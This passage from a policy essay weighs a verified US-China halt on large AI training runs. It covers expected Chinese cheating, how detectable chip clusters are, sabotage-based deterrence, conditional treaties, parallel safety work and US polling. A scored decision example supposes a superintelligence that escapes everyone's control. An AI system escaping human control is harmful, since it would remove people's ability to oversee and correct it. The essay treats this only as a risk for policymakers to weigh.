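The next step in the argument is that a verified limit would bind China too. Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They expect American companies to obey because US courts enforce treaties, and the Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies do not. The lagging country would then gain, in their view, by slowing everyone else down. They compare the cheating they expect with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms agreements.

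They also call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. The same model can draft a legal brief or a hacking campaign, and an inspector counting the equipment would notice no difference.

That is a strong objection to a treaty that regulates how people use AI. A cap on training is easier to check, as long as the runs it forbids are large. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find sites with 100,000 H100s and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 would be very hard to find. Inspectors would therefore miss some small clusters, so the cap works only if those clusters are too slow to matter.

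Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on finding chips. They want to deny China advanced hardware, including chips that have already left the factory, and they describe how badly current controls are leaking. If chips are too easy to hide for a treaty to work, they are also too easy to hide for an embargo, which gives Americans no right to enter a Chinese data centre. But American companies could keep working while an embargo leaked, so hawks can tolerate flaws in export controls that they would not tolerate in a halt.

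Dodge and Hochberg note that other governments knew about Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty but lacked the will to respond, which is a different weakness from the one they emphasise. In a halt, the United States could respond to Chinese cheating by letting its own companies resume training, which they would be eager to do. That would restart the race and would not prevent superintelligence, but it would limit how far China could get ahead.

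Dodge and Hochberg's claim that Beijing wants AI limits as a trap also conflicts with the 2024 talks, where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI.

Whether a senator sees a halt as protecting the United States or helping Beijing depends on how she combines these judgements, and most of all on how likely she thinks it is that Americans could control a superintelligence if they built it first.

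Suppose a senator gives 100 points to an American superintelligence that stays under control, 50 to a halt that both countries keep, 0 to a superintelligence that China controls, and −500 to one that nobody controls. She thinks the United States would win an open race four times out of five, and that China would build superintelligence first if it cheated on a halt. If she puts the chance of losing control at 2 percent, whoever builds it, racing is worth 68 points, more than a halt that both countries keep. At 10 percent, racing is worth only 22 points, and the halt is better as long as she thinks the chance of cheating is below 28 percent. The scores are invented, but they show why better inspections could win over a senator who puts the risk at 10 percent but not one who puts it at 2 percent.

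### Three rival proposals

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter countries from seeking dominance through superintelligence. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain such dominance, its rivals would disrupt the project, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking data centres.

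This would appeal to a hawk because it needs no trust, treaty or Chinese inspectors. But the threat is mutual, so Americans would have to accept Chinese sabotage of American laboratories. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post warns that such a balance could escalate into war. Article XII of MIRI's draft contains a similar threat, but as a last resort after inspections and sanctions.

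The same article proposes a conditional treaty. Trump and Xi would sign it now, but it would restrict development only when models came close to posing a global threat. AI safety institutes from many countries, including China, would judge when that had happened. Governments would enforce the limits by controlling computing power, on equal terms that would replace the current export controls.

A senator who thinks superintelligence is far away could vote for a conditional treaty and give up little. The weakness of such a treaty is its trigger. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that governments must act before a company trains it. The United States and China could also disagree about whether the trigger had been reached. Some officials might have seen the Hugging Face break-in as a danger sign, and others as an ordinary security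 failure. For the limits to take effect quickly, both countries would need to count chips and admit inspectors in advance, so the treaty would raise many of the political difficulties of a halt from the start.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes a more modest approach. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls it "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer out of self-interest, and officials would exchange warnings and methods for testing models. Binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer but also 2 percent more capable.

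Sheehan also thinks Washington should walk away if Beijing offers safety measures only in exchange for chips, because officials who don't care about safety will not do the work well. This argument is convincing for safety research, which depends on effort that outsiders can't easily judge. It applies less to a cap on training, because inspectors could check whether China had exceeded the cap whatever its motives.

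| Approach | What American companies would have to stop now | What Congress would have to approve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified halt | All training above the limit | The agreement and rules for companies | Voters and senators must accept the danger and Chinese inspectors |
| Threat of sabotage | Nothing | Nothing new | China may sabotage American laboratories |
| Conditional treaty | Nothing until the trigger | The treaty and the rules it would later apply | Someone must recognise the danger in time |
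| Parallel action | Only what American law requires | Nothing for the talks | Neither country has to slow down |

Sheehan's approach is closest to the dialogue that Bessent leads, and an administration could adopt it tomorrow. He admits that it may prove insufficient.

### How voters respond when China enters the question

Mentioning China as a rival makes Americans more likely to favor fast AI development. America's New Majority Project, a polling group linked to the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of Chinese leadership. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33 percent.

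The group also found that 74 percent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, including 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. Only 4 percent trusted it a great deal. Opponents of a treaty could use this finding effectively in advertisements, but it doesn't show that three-quarters of Americans would reject a treaty with inspections, because people can distrust a government and still want to inspect it.

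*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults that RAND, a policy research organisation, conducted in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72 percent answered 6 or higher when asked how important it was for the United States to be "the world leader in AI development and use", and the same share did so when asked how concerned they would be if China were the leader. Yet when asked whom they would trust most to manage increasingly capable AI, more than half of those who chose a type of institution picked a multinational or public-private partnership, though the most common single answer was "none of the above".

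People who were more worried about Chinese dominance were more likely to choose the American government or private firms, but their worry made no significant difference to whether they chose a multinational partnership. The question did not specify the partnership's members, and many respondents may have imagined Britain and Japan rather than China.

Another survey of several countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation and that Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Public opinion constrains Beijing less than Washington, but a halt overseen by an international body does not seem popular in either country.

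The wording of the halt itself also matters, and a president would probably do better to promise a pause until inspectors could show that AI was safe than to promise a ban. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for AI limits, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. But in a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules.

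Easing chip export controls would be a liability in such a campaign. According to American Compass, a conservative think tank, 58 percent of Americans want a complete ban on exports of advanced AI chips to China, including majorities in both parties. Winning the AI race is very or somewhat important to 54 percent of Americans, but to only 39 percent of Democrats. Voters seem to care more about keeping chips from China than about winning the race, which helps the case for a halt but not for the concessions Beijing would want in return.

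None of these polls measures support for an agreement that names China as the partner, so the most important question remains open. A useful survey would describe the same halt to every respondent and vary only the details about China. Some would read that Beijing had signed it, others that American inspectors could enter Chinese data centres, and others that Chinese inspectors could enter American ones.

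### Whom the argument could move

The security argument is most likely to persuade the first of the three groups of likely opponents, the senators who distrust China. Some already accept part of it. Lankford told Semafor that the Chinese would face threats to their culture from AI "just the same as we would on ours". A dovish president could also use the argument to answer the suspicion that he would sign any treaty, even one that China was going to break. If he believes that a secret Chinese superintelligence would kill Americans, he has as much reason as a hawk to insist on strict inspections.

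Even these senators would probably reject MIRI's text as written. Blumenthal would want Article IV to protect American code, and almost any hawk would want to remove Beijing's power to block an inspection. The senators might also pay more attention to a general or an intelligence chief than to researchers who already wanted a halt. Dodge and Hochberg would be harder to persuade, because they think no agreement could restrain the Chinese government, whatever the inspection rules.

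The argument is unlikely to persuade people who oppose any limit on AI, because they would see even a halt that China obeyed perfectly as a loss. More information may not help, since RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people more familiar with AI applications consider American leadership more important. A serious accident, or a public warning from a company that stood to lose money by giving it, would be more likely to change their minds.

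An argument about China would not persuade senators who oppose the president for partisan reasons, but it could make a no vote more awkward to defend. A Republican who blocked a Democratic president's halt, or a Democrat who blocked Trump's, would have to explain why Chinese laboratories should be free to continue.
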